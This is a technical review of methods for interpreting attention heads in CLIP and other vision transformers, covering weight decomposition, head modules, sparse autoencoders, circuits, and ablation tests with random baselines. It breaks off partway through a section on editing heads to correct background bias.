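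These images are also limited as evidence about a head because the class token at a given layer combines that head's output with the outputs of the other heads and all earlier layers. Photographs of red objects may align with L23H8's red direction because a different head added that component to the class token. The test therefore supports the description of the direction, but it doesn't show that L23H8 uses the direction when processing those photographs.

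### What the weights leave out

Putting the decomposition of the matrix into the earlier formula for a head's direct contribution shows exactly what information is missing:

$$c^{l,h} = \sum_{j=1}^{64} \Big( \sigma_j \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i \langle u_j, z_i \rangle \Big) P v_j .$$

The directions $P v_j$ are the same for every image. The number in brackets measures how much of each direction the head writes for a particular image, and it depends on the attention weights $\alpha_i$ and the tokens $z_i$. SITH has access only to $\sigma_j$, so it can identify what a head is able to write, but not how often or how strongly the head writes it.

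Suppose a head has a direction for "red" with a strength of 3 and one for "winter" with a strength of 1. Suppose also that, on real images, the attention-weighted tokens extend at most 0.1 along the input direction for "red" and up to 0.9 along the one for "winter". The head then writes at most 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 of "red" and up to 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 of "winter". SITH would rank "red" first, while principal component analysis of the outputs would probably rank "winter" first. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge that a direction's contribution depends on the inputs and on attention, but they still use a head's five largest singular values to describe its main roles.

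The weights don't determine the sign of a direction either. Reversing both $u_j$ and $v_j$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so "red" and the opposite of red are equally valid descriptions of the same output direction. COMP uses only positive coefficients, so it describes one end of the axis. Checking whether the images mostly fall at that end requires the head's outputs.

The input directions make this more puzzling. In L23H8, the direction that writes blue is paired with an input direction for yellow, and the one that writes purple is paired with an input direction for orange. Gentile and colleagues treat these pairs as evidence that the head's inputs and outputs match, because both are colours, but it isn't obvious why a yellow patch should make an image's representation bluer. The descriptions of the inputs may also be partly wrong, since fidelity was slightly lower for input directions, possibly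 because they describe tokens from an earlier stage of the network.

Outputs have the opposite weakness, because they show only what the chosen images bring out. If a head has a direction for X-rays, its outputs on holiday photographs probably wouldn't show it, even though the weights contain it. SITH is therefore better for checking whether a model can represent something rare or unwanted, but outputs on images from a particular application are better evidence of what a head contributes there. Gentile and colleagues also use SITH's directions to edit the model. Computing the number in brackets for each of these directions on a set of images combines the two kinds of evidence, but gives up the advantage of not needing images.

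Weights also make it easy to compare two versions of a model. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 on flowers, pets or birds and found that the heads' output directions barely changed. They also applied SITH to the difference between the old and new matrices, and GPT-5-mini classified most of the resulting directions as relevant to the new task. For flowers, however, a direction counted as relevant if at least one of its five entries was about plants or nature, and many of the original model's directions might pass that test too.

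Both ways of splitting heads greatly increase the number of things to name. The last four layers of ViT-L/14 have 64 heads but 4,096 output directions, and listing five entries for each direction gives 20,480 entries. Gentile and colleagues considered this too many to read by hand, so they had GPT-5-mini sort the directions. Even a clear description of one direction may cover only part of a concept. Heads L22H11 and L23H8 in the same model both deal with colours, so L23H8's direction for red is probably not the only place where the model represents red.

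## Finding concepts carried by several heads

Some concepts appear only when one adds up the outputs of several heads. Suppose a signal $s$ is +1 on images with snow and −1 on images without it, and an unrelated signal $n$ is +2 or −2, independently of $s$. Head 1 writes $s + n$ and head 2 writes $s - n$, both along the same direction. Four kinds of image are then equally common:

| Snow signal s | Unrelated signal n | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
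|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| −1 | +2 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 |

Each head's output has a variance of 5, and snow accounts for 1 of that, or 20%. When the heads' outputs are added, the unrelated signal cancels and leaves $2s$, so snow accounts for all of the variance.

Labelling each head from the images that change its output most would miss the snow concept. Sorting the images by head 1's output puts every image with $n = +2$ ahead of every image with $n = -2$, whether or not it shows snow. Sorting by head 2's output puts the $n = -2$ images first. Both heads would seem to encode the unrelated signal and neither would seem to encode snow, although the model's output contains only snow. Splitting each head's output into separate directions wouldn't help, because each head writes along only one direction.

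The other signals in real heads are unlikely to cancel so neatly, but a shared concept can explain more of the variance in the sum than in any single head even without exact cancellation. Suppose ten heads each write $s$ plus an independent signal that is +2 or −2. Snow still explains 20% of the variance in each head. In the sum, the ten copies of $s$ add up to $10s$, which has a variance of 100, while the independent signals have a total variance of only 40, so snow explains 71%.

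Gandelsman and colleagues suggested this kind of cooperation as one reason some heads have no clear theme. Testing every combination of heads to find it quickly becomes impractical, because the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 form 41,664 sets of three and more than 7.6 million sets of five.

### Collecting the heads closest to a concept

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, avoid trying combinations by scoring each head separately. They represent a concept by a vector $v$, measure how closely every head's output points in that direction, and call the top few heads the concept's module. If $a^{l,h}(I)$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds to the class token for image $I$, and $D$ is a set of images that show the concept, then

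$$\text{module} = \underset{(l,h)}{\operatorname{arg\,TopK}}\; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{I \in D} \cos\big(a^{l,h}(I),\, v\big) .$$

The user chooses $K$, the number of heads. For an image classifier, the concept vector for a class is that class's row in the final weight matrix. For other concepts, the user can average the model's internal vectors over examples of the concept and, if contrasting examples are available, subtract the average over those. The method therefore doesn't need a text encoder.

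The vision experiment used a ViT-B/32 trained to classify ImageNet images. For each class, Su and colleagues scored all the heads on 200 training images and kept the top three as the class's module. They support the choice of three with plots of the sorted scores for six classes. The module for "tabby cat" is in the last layers.

To test the modules, the researchers multiplied the outputs of the three heads by a factor between −1 and 1. Negative factors reduced accuracy on the target class to 0%. Accuracy on the whole validation set did not fall much on average, though some edits also seemed to impair recognition of similar classes. This is evidence that the three heads matter more for the target class than for most others.

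However, the way the method selects heads makes a drop in the target class almost certain. Apart from normalisation, a class score is the dot product of the final vector with the same row that served as the concept vector. Suppose "tabby cat" scores 15, with 6 points from the module, and the runner-up scores 10. Reversing the module's output changes its 6 points to −6, so "tabby cat" falls to 3, below the runner-up. This would happen even if earlier parts of the network had recognised the cat and the three heads only passed on the result.

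The method also misses the cooperation in the snow example. On snowy images, head 1 writes 3 or −1. Along a single direction, the cosine similarity is 1 for any positive number and −1 for any negative one, so head 1's average score is 0. Head 2 also scores 0, although the sum of the two heads would score 1. Because cosine similarity does not depend on length, a third head that always wrote 0.01 towards snow would score 1 and rank first.

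A module is a collection of heads that each point towards the concept individually. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their method of selecting heads doesn't establish causation and that a module may contain too many heads or too few. Reversing the three heads one at a time would show whether the class depends on all of them, but the published test reverses all three together.

In the language model Gemma-2-2B, the same method gave mixed results on how precisely a module matches its name. Reversing the five heads of a "French" module cut the share of French answers to French questions from 85.35% to 1.66%. But reversing a "San Francisco" module led the model to include New York City and London in a list of Californian cities, so that module seems to affect how the model handles geography beyond San Francisco.

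### One dictionary for all the heads in a layer

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each vector from a few of them. Unlike TextSpan's phrases, the entries are learned and have no names at first. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained such dictionaries on the attention layers of language models. They joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one long vector, so a single entry could cover several heads.

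Each entry $d_i$ then consists of one slice per head, and the lengths of the slices show roughly how much each head contributes. The share of head $k$ in entry $i$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert} .$$

In the snow example, the joined output of the two heads is

$$(s + n,\; s - n) = s\,(1, 1) + n\,(1, -1) .$$

The direction (1, 1) carries only snow, and (1, −1) carries only the unrelated signal. Each head has a 50% share in the snow direction. The two signals can therefore be separated when the heads' outputs are joined, but not within either head alone.

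Training doesn't guarantee this separation, though. With one dictionary entry for each of the four kinds of image, the autoencoder could rebuild every output from a single entry, while separate entries for the two signals would require two at a time. An autoencoder trained to use few entries at once could well learn the first dictionary, which mixes snow with the unrelated signal.

Kissane and colleagues trained a dictionary for every layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 144 heads. They inspected 30 entries per layer and could interpret about 80% of them. They also examined the ten entries with the largest share in each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

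These counts rely on human judgement, but an independent test supported one of the cases. Removing head 10.2 made the model worse at both copying digits and completing web addresses, and the effect on each task was larger than that of removing any other head in the layer. This is evidence that one head can have several roles. It is weaker evidence of how often several heads share a role, because the ten entries chosen for a head are those to which other heads contribute least.

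He, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured sharing more directly in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They trained a replacement for each attention layer to match the original layer's output. The replacement has hundreds of times as many heads, each of which writes along a single direction. In Pythia-160M, another language model, about 6,000 of these heads replace the 12 in a layer, and only 64 are active for any one token.

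To trace a unit back to the original heads, He and colleagues counted how many heads it takes to account for more than 90% of the unit's output. The results were similar across layers:

| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| One | About half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

One unit, for example, helps the model predict the word "you" when "you" followed similar words earlier in the text. Two of the original heads contribute almost equally to this unit.

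According to the paper's main text, about 25% of units are spread over several heads, but the counts in its appendix add up to about half. The 25% figure matches those counts only if "several" means three or more. The 90% threshold can also make sharing look more even than it is. For example, a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head and 10% from another counts as a two-head unit, although a label based on the first head would describe most of its output.

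The counts also depend on how well the replacement works. In one comparison, it left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, and most of the units never became active. Groups of 64 units share the weights that determine where they attend, so the units aren't fully independent. Each replacement covers only one layer, so it can't identify a concept that heads in different layers carry together.

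The units don't come with names, so He et al. had GPT-4o describe a sample of them and then predict their behaviour from the descriptions. In 24 comparisons with the entries of ordinary sparse autoencoders, the units scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no clear difference in the other 15. They are about as easy to interpret as the autoencoder entries, and they also show which earlier words an output came from.

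Both studies used language models, so they don't show how often heads in a vision transformer share a concept. But joining outputs should be easy to transfer. In ViT-L/14, the 16 heads of a layer would give a joined vector of 1,024 numbers per token. One could then describe each dictionary entry by mapping its slices into CLIP's shared space and adding them.

### Following one neuron through every head

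A neuron in an earlier layer offers another way to group heads, because all the heads that follow can pass on its signal. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, followed these routes in a version of CLIP that uses a convolutional network instead of a vision transformer. It has only one attention layer, at the very end. For neuron $n$ and head $h$, the contribution to the image representation is

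$$r^{n,h}(I) = \Big( \sum_i \alpha_i^h(I)\, z_{i,n}(I) \Big)\, w^{n,h} ,$$

where $z_{i,n}$ is the neuron's activation at image position $i$, $\alpha_i^h$ is the attention weight, and $w^{n,h}$ is a fixed row of the head's value-output matrix. Only the number in brackets changes from one image to the next.

The formula already implies that one direction is enough to represent each pair of a neuron and a head, since a pair can only write multiples of $w^{n,h}$. Bu and Gandelsman report this as a finding. Replacing every pair's output with its main direction left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%.

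A neuron's total contribution through all the heads varies along several directions. Keeping only one direction per neuron lowered accuracy to 66.9%, while keeping four gave 70.0%. The heads pass on the same neuron's signal in different directions and in proportions that vary with the image, so no single head accounts for the neuron's effect on the output.

One neuron, for instance, responds most strongly to butterflies. The part of its signal that passes through head 21 is largest for butterflies on clothing. TextSpan's description of head 21 includes "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", which seem to refer to cameras and cars. A reader of this list alone would not guess that the head passes on information about butterflies.

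The most important 20% of the pairs were enough to keep the loss in accuracy to about 5%, so a user could ignore the rest. However, Bu and Gandelsman found unrelated images among those that produced the largest contributions, even for the butterfly pair, so the pairs do not isolate concepts perfectly.

This is a workshop paper about a different type of network, so it is only indirect evidence for vision transformers. Gandelsman and colleagues also treated the heads jointly when they measured second-order effects in a vision transformer, but their measurements don't show which head passes on which part of a neuron's signal.

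### Circuits that link concepts across layers

A concept can also build up over several layers, for example from fur to a four-legged animal to a dog. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) represents the connections between such concepts as a concept circuit, a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose links show how strongly one concept promotes another in a later layer.

Chen and colleagues obtained the concepts from a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary that approximates the network's feed-forward blocks. At each layer, the transcoder converts the block's input into a few active concepts. It then predicts the block's output from the concepts active in that layer and all earlier layers. They used 6,144 dictionary entries and kept about 35 active.

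In the trained dictionary, each concept $t$ has an encoder vector $e_t$, which determines what activates it. Each concept $s$ has decoder vectors $d_{s,l}$, which determine what it writes to layer $l$. The strength of the link from $s$ to $t$ is

$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = p_{st}\, \Big\langle \sum_{l} d_{s,l},\; e_t \Big\rangle ,$$

where the sum covers the layers between the two concepts and $p_{st}$ is how often they are active together. Suppose "fur" writes a total of (2, 1) and "dog" responds to (1, 0.5). The dot product is 2.5. If the two are active together 10% of the time, the link has a strength of 0.25.

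The circuit depends on the factor $p_{st}$ as well as the weights. Chen and colleagues added this factor because unrelated concepts can have large dot products even though they rarely occur together. To check the links, they mean-ablated the ten concepts most strongly linked to a class, for each of 50 ImageNet classes. The table shows average accuracy.

| Ablated concepts | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
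|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by dot product alone | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by joint activity alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by the combined measure | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined measure clearly works best for CLIP and the supervised model. For DINO, its advantage over the dot product is only 0.05. Removing random concepts raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06, so a difference this small may not be meaningful.

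Circuits can also suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, which word lists and background labels can't do. Chen and colleagues searched for concepts that a model relies on to recognize a class but that rarely occur with that class. In a supervised ViT-B/16, they found graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird". A person still had to look at images to identify the concepts.

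However, these circuits are weak evidence of which heads carry a concept. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionaries mainly capture feed-forward blocks and reflect attention only indirectly. If a patch contains fur and the class token later represents a dog, some head must have moved information from the patch to the class token, but the circuit can link "fur" to "dog" without identifying that head. Circuits therefore complement methods that group heads but can't replace them.

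### The dispute over modular heads

The importance of finding concepts carried by several heads depends on how separate the heads' roles are. In the modular account, each head has its own role, so one can understand the layer by understanding each head. In the distributed account, each head supplies only part of a signal, mixed with other things, so analysing heads separately would give an incomplete picture however good the descriptions were.

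*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) largely supports the modular view. The study examines what determines which tokens a head attends to in two 12-layer models, a supervised ViT-B/16 and DINOv2. It first splits each token vector into the average over all images and positions, a part that depends only on position, and a remainder that depends on the image's content. As a check, the researchers tried to predict a token's position from the content part and did no better than chance.

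Next, they applied singular value decomposition to each head's query-key matrix, which determines how strongly one token attends to another. Before normalisation, the attention score for tokens $x$ and $y$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\, \langle x, u_i \rangle \langle y, v_i \rangle .$$

Each term, or mode, matches one property of the attending token with one property of the token it attends to. One mode might match an eye with the head around it, while another might match the left side of an image with the right. Each model has 144 heads with 64 modes per head, or 9,216 modes in total.

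The researchers measured each mode's strength on 5,000 ImageNet images, separately for position and content. Interactions involving content dominated in both models, especially in deeper layers. Most modes specialised in content, position or a particular combination of the two, and whole heads differed in the same way. The researchers concluded that analysing heads one by one is not fundamentally incomplete.

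But in their appendix, they attribute the finer specialisation to modes rather than whole heads, since different modes of the same head support different interactions. This fits the earlier evidence that a head can contain several concepts, so a single label per head seems less adequate. The published results are mostly plots, so it's hard to tell how specialised a typical head is.

The study's comparison of modes may also exaggerate their specialisation, because it first expresses a mode's strength as a share of the head's total for each type of interaction. For example, a head might have 90 units of content interaction and 10 of position interaction, with one mode accounting for 3 of the content units and 1 of the position units. That mode has 3.3% of the content total and 10% of the position total, so it appears to be 75% about position, although 75% of its actual strength comes from content.

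Even perfect specialisation in this sense would not settle the dispute over concepts. "Content" ranges from colour to dog breeds, so two heads could both be pure content heads and still share the representation of snow. The analysis also concerns where heads attend, whereas a head's label usually describes what it writes. The two heads in the snow example could attend to the same patches based on the same features.

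A mixture of the two accounts seems more likely than either alone. ViT-L/14 has a clear head for letters but at least two for colours, and in Pythia-160M about half of the units came mainly from one head. Measuring this proportion in CLIP would require decomposing its attention layers the same way and tracing the resulting units to their heads.

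## Testing whether a head's label is true

If the label "snow" is true of a head, the head's output should differ between images with and without snow, and it should change when someone edits the snow out of a photograph. If the model also relies on the head, removing the head should make the model worse at recognising snow. The first two predictions concern what the head responds to and the third concerns what the model does with the head's output, so a label can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

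### Looking at the images that activate the head

The quickest check is to rank many images by how strongly the head responds and see whether the top ones fit the label. A head's output is a vector, so the user first has to choose one number to measure the response, such as how far the output extends along the head's strongest direction. If the label is "snow", similarity to that word would be a poor choice, because many of the top-ranked images may well show snow for almost any head.

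Even a good ranking tends to favour labels that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a neuron that responds only to pets. The test images include two dogs and a cat, which activate the neuron, and three other animals, which don't.

| Label | Activating images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that activate the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
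| Cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 |

Looking at the top images measures only the middle column, where "animal" does as well as "pet". The last column requires starting from images of the concept. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) does this by generating images of each candidate label with a text-to-image model and averaging the neuron's response to them. If $a(k)$ is the average response to images of label $k$, the label's score is

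$$\phi(k) = \frac{a(k) - \min_t a(t)}{\max_t a(t) - \min_t a(t)} ,$$

where $t$ runs over all candidate labels. If the average responses range from 2 to 10 and the label's images get 8, it scores 0.75. This test favours labels that are too narrow, since pictures of dogs activate the pet neuron just as reliably as pictures of pets in general. A user needs both columns to settle on "pet".

Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, test whether a label predicts a feature's response to new images. They had GPT-4.1 label features learned from vision models. They then gave it each label with up to 200 new images, half of which activated the feature, and asked which images showed the concept. They scored its answers with F1, which combines the two columns of the table. Random guessing gets 50%.

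With the best settings, the labels averaged between 67% and 71% on synthetic faces, tissue slides and satellite images. The judge's mistakes account for only part of the gap to 100%. When the researchers trained directions for known facial attributes, the true attribute names scored 88% and the automatic labels scored 85% to 88%. So GPT-4.1 can find and apply a good label when a feature matches a familiar concept, but many learned features don't match one.

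The images that activate a head most strongly are not always the best evidence for its label. Meissen and colleagues describe a feature for pale staining in tissue that responded most to empty slides. Labels based on the most extreme images scored 63.6% on tissue and 65.0% on satellite images, compared with up to 69.9% and 71.2% for labels based on a wider range. These experiments used individual features rather than attention heads, but blank images could easily top the ranking for a head that encodes pale colours too.

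### Changing the concept in the image

Photographs of snow also tend to show mountains, winter coats and a lot of white, so a ranking of photographs doesn't reveal whether the head responds to the snow or to one of these other features. A counterfactual image, in which only the snow has changed, can show whether the head responds to the snow itself.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, used such edits on a head that seems to respond to the text stamped on chest X-rays. They searched a ViT-B/16 trained on ordinary photographs for heads with unusually concentrated attention. On the first X-ray they examined, head L8H10 placed 34.6% of its attention on a single corner patch, where the image had an annotation. Evenly spread attention would place about 0.5% on each patch, and no other head placed more than 12.4% on any patch.

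The 34.6% is for one patch on one image, and the typical effect is weaker. Muhumuza and Kalenzi flagged an X-ray if the head attended to the corner patches, on average, more than twice as much as to the central ones. They flagged 123 of their 200 X-rays. In those, a corner patch received 1.64% of the attention on average, about three times an even share.

The researchers first covered the corner with uniform grey, but the grey square stood out and attracted even more of the head's attention. They then used inpainting, which fills the area with texture resembling the surrounding tissue. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the flagged images and hardly changed in the others (a factor of 0.99). Some rise was inevitable, since attention weights add up to one.

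This is good evidence that the head attends to something in the corner, but not that it detects text. Inpainting removes both the letters and their contrast with the background, and the head also attended to the grey square, which contained no letters. Muhumuza and Kalenzi also call L8H10 a "corner-contrast detector", and that label fits all their results. Pasting a bright shape without letters into the corner would help decide between the two labels.

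Clean edits are also possible for only some concepts. Meissen and colleagues generated pairs of images meant to differ in a single feature and gave them to GPT-4.1 to use as evidence when writing a label. The table compares the resulting scores with those for other kinds of contrasting images.

| Contrasting images | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random images with low activation | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
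| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

The counterfactuals improved the labels for faces, where the generator can remove a pair of glasses and leave the rest of the image unchanged, but made them worse for tissue and satellite images. "Open water" can fill a whole satellite image, so removing it means replacing the picture, and it isn't clear what should take its place. Even for faces, the gain depended on which model wrote the labels. With the open model Qwen3-VL, random images scored 66.9% and counterfactuals 64.7%.

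This study used counterfactuals as evidence for writing labels and real images for the test. Counterfactuals should have the same limit when used to test a head's label, though. A small edit can test "glasses" or "text in the corner", but testing a head labelled "places" requires replacing the whole scene, which changes the colours, the lighting and much else.

### Ablating the head

Ablating a head tests whether the model uses what the head writes. A drop in overall accuracy is weak evidence about the label, so a better test compares the drop on a task that depends on the concept with the drop on tasks that don't. For heads that seem to encode demographic information, Yasser and colleagues also require the model's predictions to change in the direction that the label implies.

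Yeo and colleagues used such a comparison to distinguish the background head L11H6 in ViT-B/16 from the association head L10H10, which TextSpan's lists don't do. Their search for the causes of CLIP's errors had identified L10H10, which at first seemed to be a background head. They then searched for the heads responsible for correct answers about the background rather than the bird, and L11H6 (which the paper once prints as L11H16) ranked first. Ablating the background heads harmed those answers far more than ablating the association heads did.

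They also tested the model on both properties at once, with captions such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean". Ablating the association heads again did little harm to its performance. The researchers argue that the model should have struggled if these heads encoded the bird and the background themselves. They conclude that the heads encode the link between the two, such as the association of water backgrounds with waterbirds.

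Besides TextSpan, Yeo and colleagues tried a method that measures how much each word in an image's caption adds to the heads' score. The top words for the background heads nearly all referred to places. For the association heads, they included "warbler", "beak" and "wings" as well as words for forests and lakes. This hints at a difference between the two groups, but a reader would be more likely to label the association heads "birds in their habitats" than "association".

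The evidence is stronger for the background label than for the association label. Removing L11H6 damages the task that its label names. The association label rests largely on tasks that removing L10H10 did not damage, although removing it also made the model less prone to the errors that had led the researchers to that head. The task comparisons include no random heads. The distinction between the two labels may also not be general, since both searches found the same heads when the researchers repeated the analysis for gender and occupation.

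### Why a null result doesn't refute a label

Removing a head may leave the model's answer unchanged because other heads carry the same information. Suppose three heads each add 2 points to the score for "snow", and "snow" leads the next class by 3. Removing one head reduces the lead to 1, so the answer is still "snow", but removing two puts the next class ahead. Someone who removed the heads one at a time and looked only at the answers would conclude that none of the three matters.

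*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measured this kind of redundancy in vision-language models choosing between what an image shows and what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases no single head's removal changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the share was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Removing a single head still reduced the favoured answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so measuring the lead can reveal effects that counting changed answers would miss.

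Later layers can also hide the effect of ablating a head, so that the change in the output understates what the head was doing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that later layers partly compensate for the ablation of many late heads in language models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some heads already counteract others in the intact model, so the compensation is not a response to damage.

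The X-ray study has the most striking null result. Muhumuza and Kalenzi removed L8H10 from two classifiers that others had fine-tuned for X-rays, and counted how many of the 200 diagnoses changed. They also removed L8H10 from the first classifier along with two other heads that had focused attention.

| Classifier | Heads removed | Changed, flagged images | Changed, other images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
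| Five diagnoses | L8H10 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Pneumonia or not | L8H10 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| Five diagnoses | L8H10, L7H2, L9H3 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Some diagnoses changed, but not noticeably more often in the flagged images, where the head attends to the corner. The results don't establish Muhumuza and Kalenzi's conclusion that many other components also carry the annotation signal, though it is possible. The classifiers may instead not use annotations at all. The two additional heads qualified because their attention was focused, and nobody had shown that they attend to annotations. Removing L8H10 from the first classifier changed only ten diagnoses, six of them in flagged images, and ten is too few to detect a modest difference.

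Another limitation is that the researchers found the head in the original ViT-B/16 but ablated it in the fine-tuned classifiers. When they fine-tuned the model themselves, the head still attended to corners in 98.4% of the flagged images, but they ablated different classifiers.

Painting out the annotation and checking whether the classifier's diagnosis changes would help explain why the ablation had no effect. If the diagnosis changes, the classifier uses the annotation, and other components must supply it when the head is ablated. If it doesn't change, the ablation may have had no effect because the classifier doesn't use the annotation. Neither result would affect the observation that L8H10 attends to high-contrast corners, because that observation concerns the head's attention and not the diagnosis.

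### Why a large effect doesn't confirm one

A head may do several things, and ablation removes them all. For example, when Kissane and colleagues removed head 10.2 from GPT-2 Small, the model got worse at both copying digits and completing web addresses. A researcher who labeled the head with either task and tested only that task would have found a large effect and considered the label confirmed.

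The size of an ablation's effect is also a poor guide to whether anyone understands the head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes a translation model in which some heads with clear attention patterns were dispensable, while some with obscure patterns were critical. An ablation can even improve a model. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, removing certain heads one at a time improved CLIP's retrieval, and removing them all together improved it further. This result identifies heads that hinder retrieval but does not show what they encode.

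Part of a large effect may come from the ablation itself. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that replacing a language model's activations with zero or with their average can push them outside the range in which the intact model operates. Later layers then receive input unlike what they normally process, and the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing concept.

### Comparing with random heads

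To rule out general damage from removing heads, the user also has to remove randomly chosen heads and compare the results. Yasser and colleagues match the random heads to the heads under test by layer, as Basile and colleagues did, and report the average and spread of ten draws.

The spread matters more than one might expect. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied heads that attend to the relevant part of an image while a vision-language model answers a question. Researchers mostly find such heads by ranking them with a score based on where they attend. Kadir and Sonntag asked the model about one picture in a strip, scored each head by its attention to that picture, and varied three choices in this procedure:

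- whether the question identifies the picture by position or by content;
- whether the attention comes from the last token of the prompt, the words of the question or the words of the answer;
- whether the strips contain comic panels or photographs.

Combining different pictures, types of question, and sources of attention gave 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. Two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads, but the median overlap fell to 84 when the pictures changed, 55 when the type of question changed, and 49 when the source of attention changed.

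They tested each set of heads in two ways. Steering forces the heads to attend to one picture in a grid of four. Its score is how much more probable the correct answer is when the heads attend to the right picture than when they attend to a wrong one. Masking stops the heads from attending to the image at all. Its score is how much the probability of the correct answer falls, minus the fall for an image that doesn't show the answer. The table gives results for the set with the highest masking score, which came from photographs, questions about content and the attention of the question's words.

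| | Steering | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen heads | 0.148 | 0.126 |
| Average of layer-matched random sets | 0.147 | −0.001 |
| Number of random sets | 20 | 250 |
| p-value | 0.43 | 0.004 |

The model clearly depends on these heads to attend to the image, but none of the 12 sets beat its layer-matched random sets at steering. Across all settings, individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so a researcher who drew only one could have found the chosen heads far better or far worse than chance. According to Kadir and Sonntag, two earlier studies of such heads each relied on a single random set.

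The number of draws also limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the chosen set, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1} .$$

With 20 draws, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Correcting for 12 tested sets multiplies this by 12, giving 0.57, so no set could pass. With 250 draws, the lowest possible p-value is 0.004, or 0.048 after the same correction. Kadir and Sonntag ran 250 draws for the two sets with the highest masking scores, and both passed.

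The result can also depend on how the random heads are chosen. When they also had to match the chosen heads in how much they attend to images, four of the 12 chosen sets beat all 20 random sets at steering. The researchers don't count this as a success, because the scores of these random sets varied just as widely. For masking, they also tested sets designed to cause general damage, including whole layers and 400 random heads. These scored at most 0.025, so general damage is unlikely to explain the 0.126.

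These heads are in the language part of the model, so the numbers don't carry over to CLIP. Kadir and Sonntag also steered at only one setting, a very strong one, and a pilot suggested that some chosen sets do stand out when the steering is weaker. Their comparisons across other models use one random draw per set, which is the practice they criticise.

When the set under test is large, a layer-matched random set can wrongly suggest that the choice of heads hardly matters, because the two sets may overlap. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed 443 of the 1,024 heads in the language model Pythia-2.8B, which destroyed 97.1% of the model's gain from repeated text. Removing a layer-matched random set destroyed 90.5%, but that set shared 222 heads with the original because some layers had too few other heads. A random set of the same size drawn only from the remaining heads destroyed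 2.9%, though it no longer matched the layers. The same problem could arise in a ViT-B/16 if a user labels seven of the 12 heads in the last layer, which leaves only five to draw from.

An easy test can also miss a real difference. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) ablated heads that make models label an object with a word written on the image. On 3,166 questions, ablating these heads instead of a layer-matched random set changed the number of correct answers by at most five at the easy and medium levels, but added 28 at the hard level. The study used only one random set per level, so the advantage at the hard level is tentative.

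Random heads can look useful when the intervention does more than remove information. Yeo and colleagues applied their full correction, which ablates some heads and strengthens class information in others, to random heads. On Waterbirds, this lowered worst-group accuracy below the unedited model's for all three model sizes. But on images of people at work, it reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy gap between men and women in the ten most biased occupations from 74.0 to 30.5 points, while correcting the chosen heads reduced it to 10.0. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't require knowing which heads encode gender.

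## Editing the model through the identified heads

Someone who knows which heads make CLIP rely on the background can try to correct the model by changing those heads, without retraining it. Whether the change fixes the error is also a practical test of the method that found the heads. However, the result depends on both which heads the person changes and how. Several published comparisons vary both at once, so a higher score doesn't always mean better identification.

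### Three ways to edit a head

Suppose CLIP has to classify a photograph of a waterbird standing on land. Each head's contribution is its score for "waterbird" minus its score for "landbird", so a positive total gives the correct answer. A background head contributes −3 along a direction for land and water, and 1 along another that tracks the bird's shape. A bird head contributes 1.5. The total is −0.5, so CLIP predicts "landbird".

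| Edit | Background head, background direction | Background head, shape direction | Bird head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
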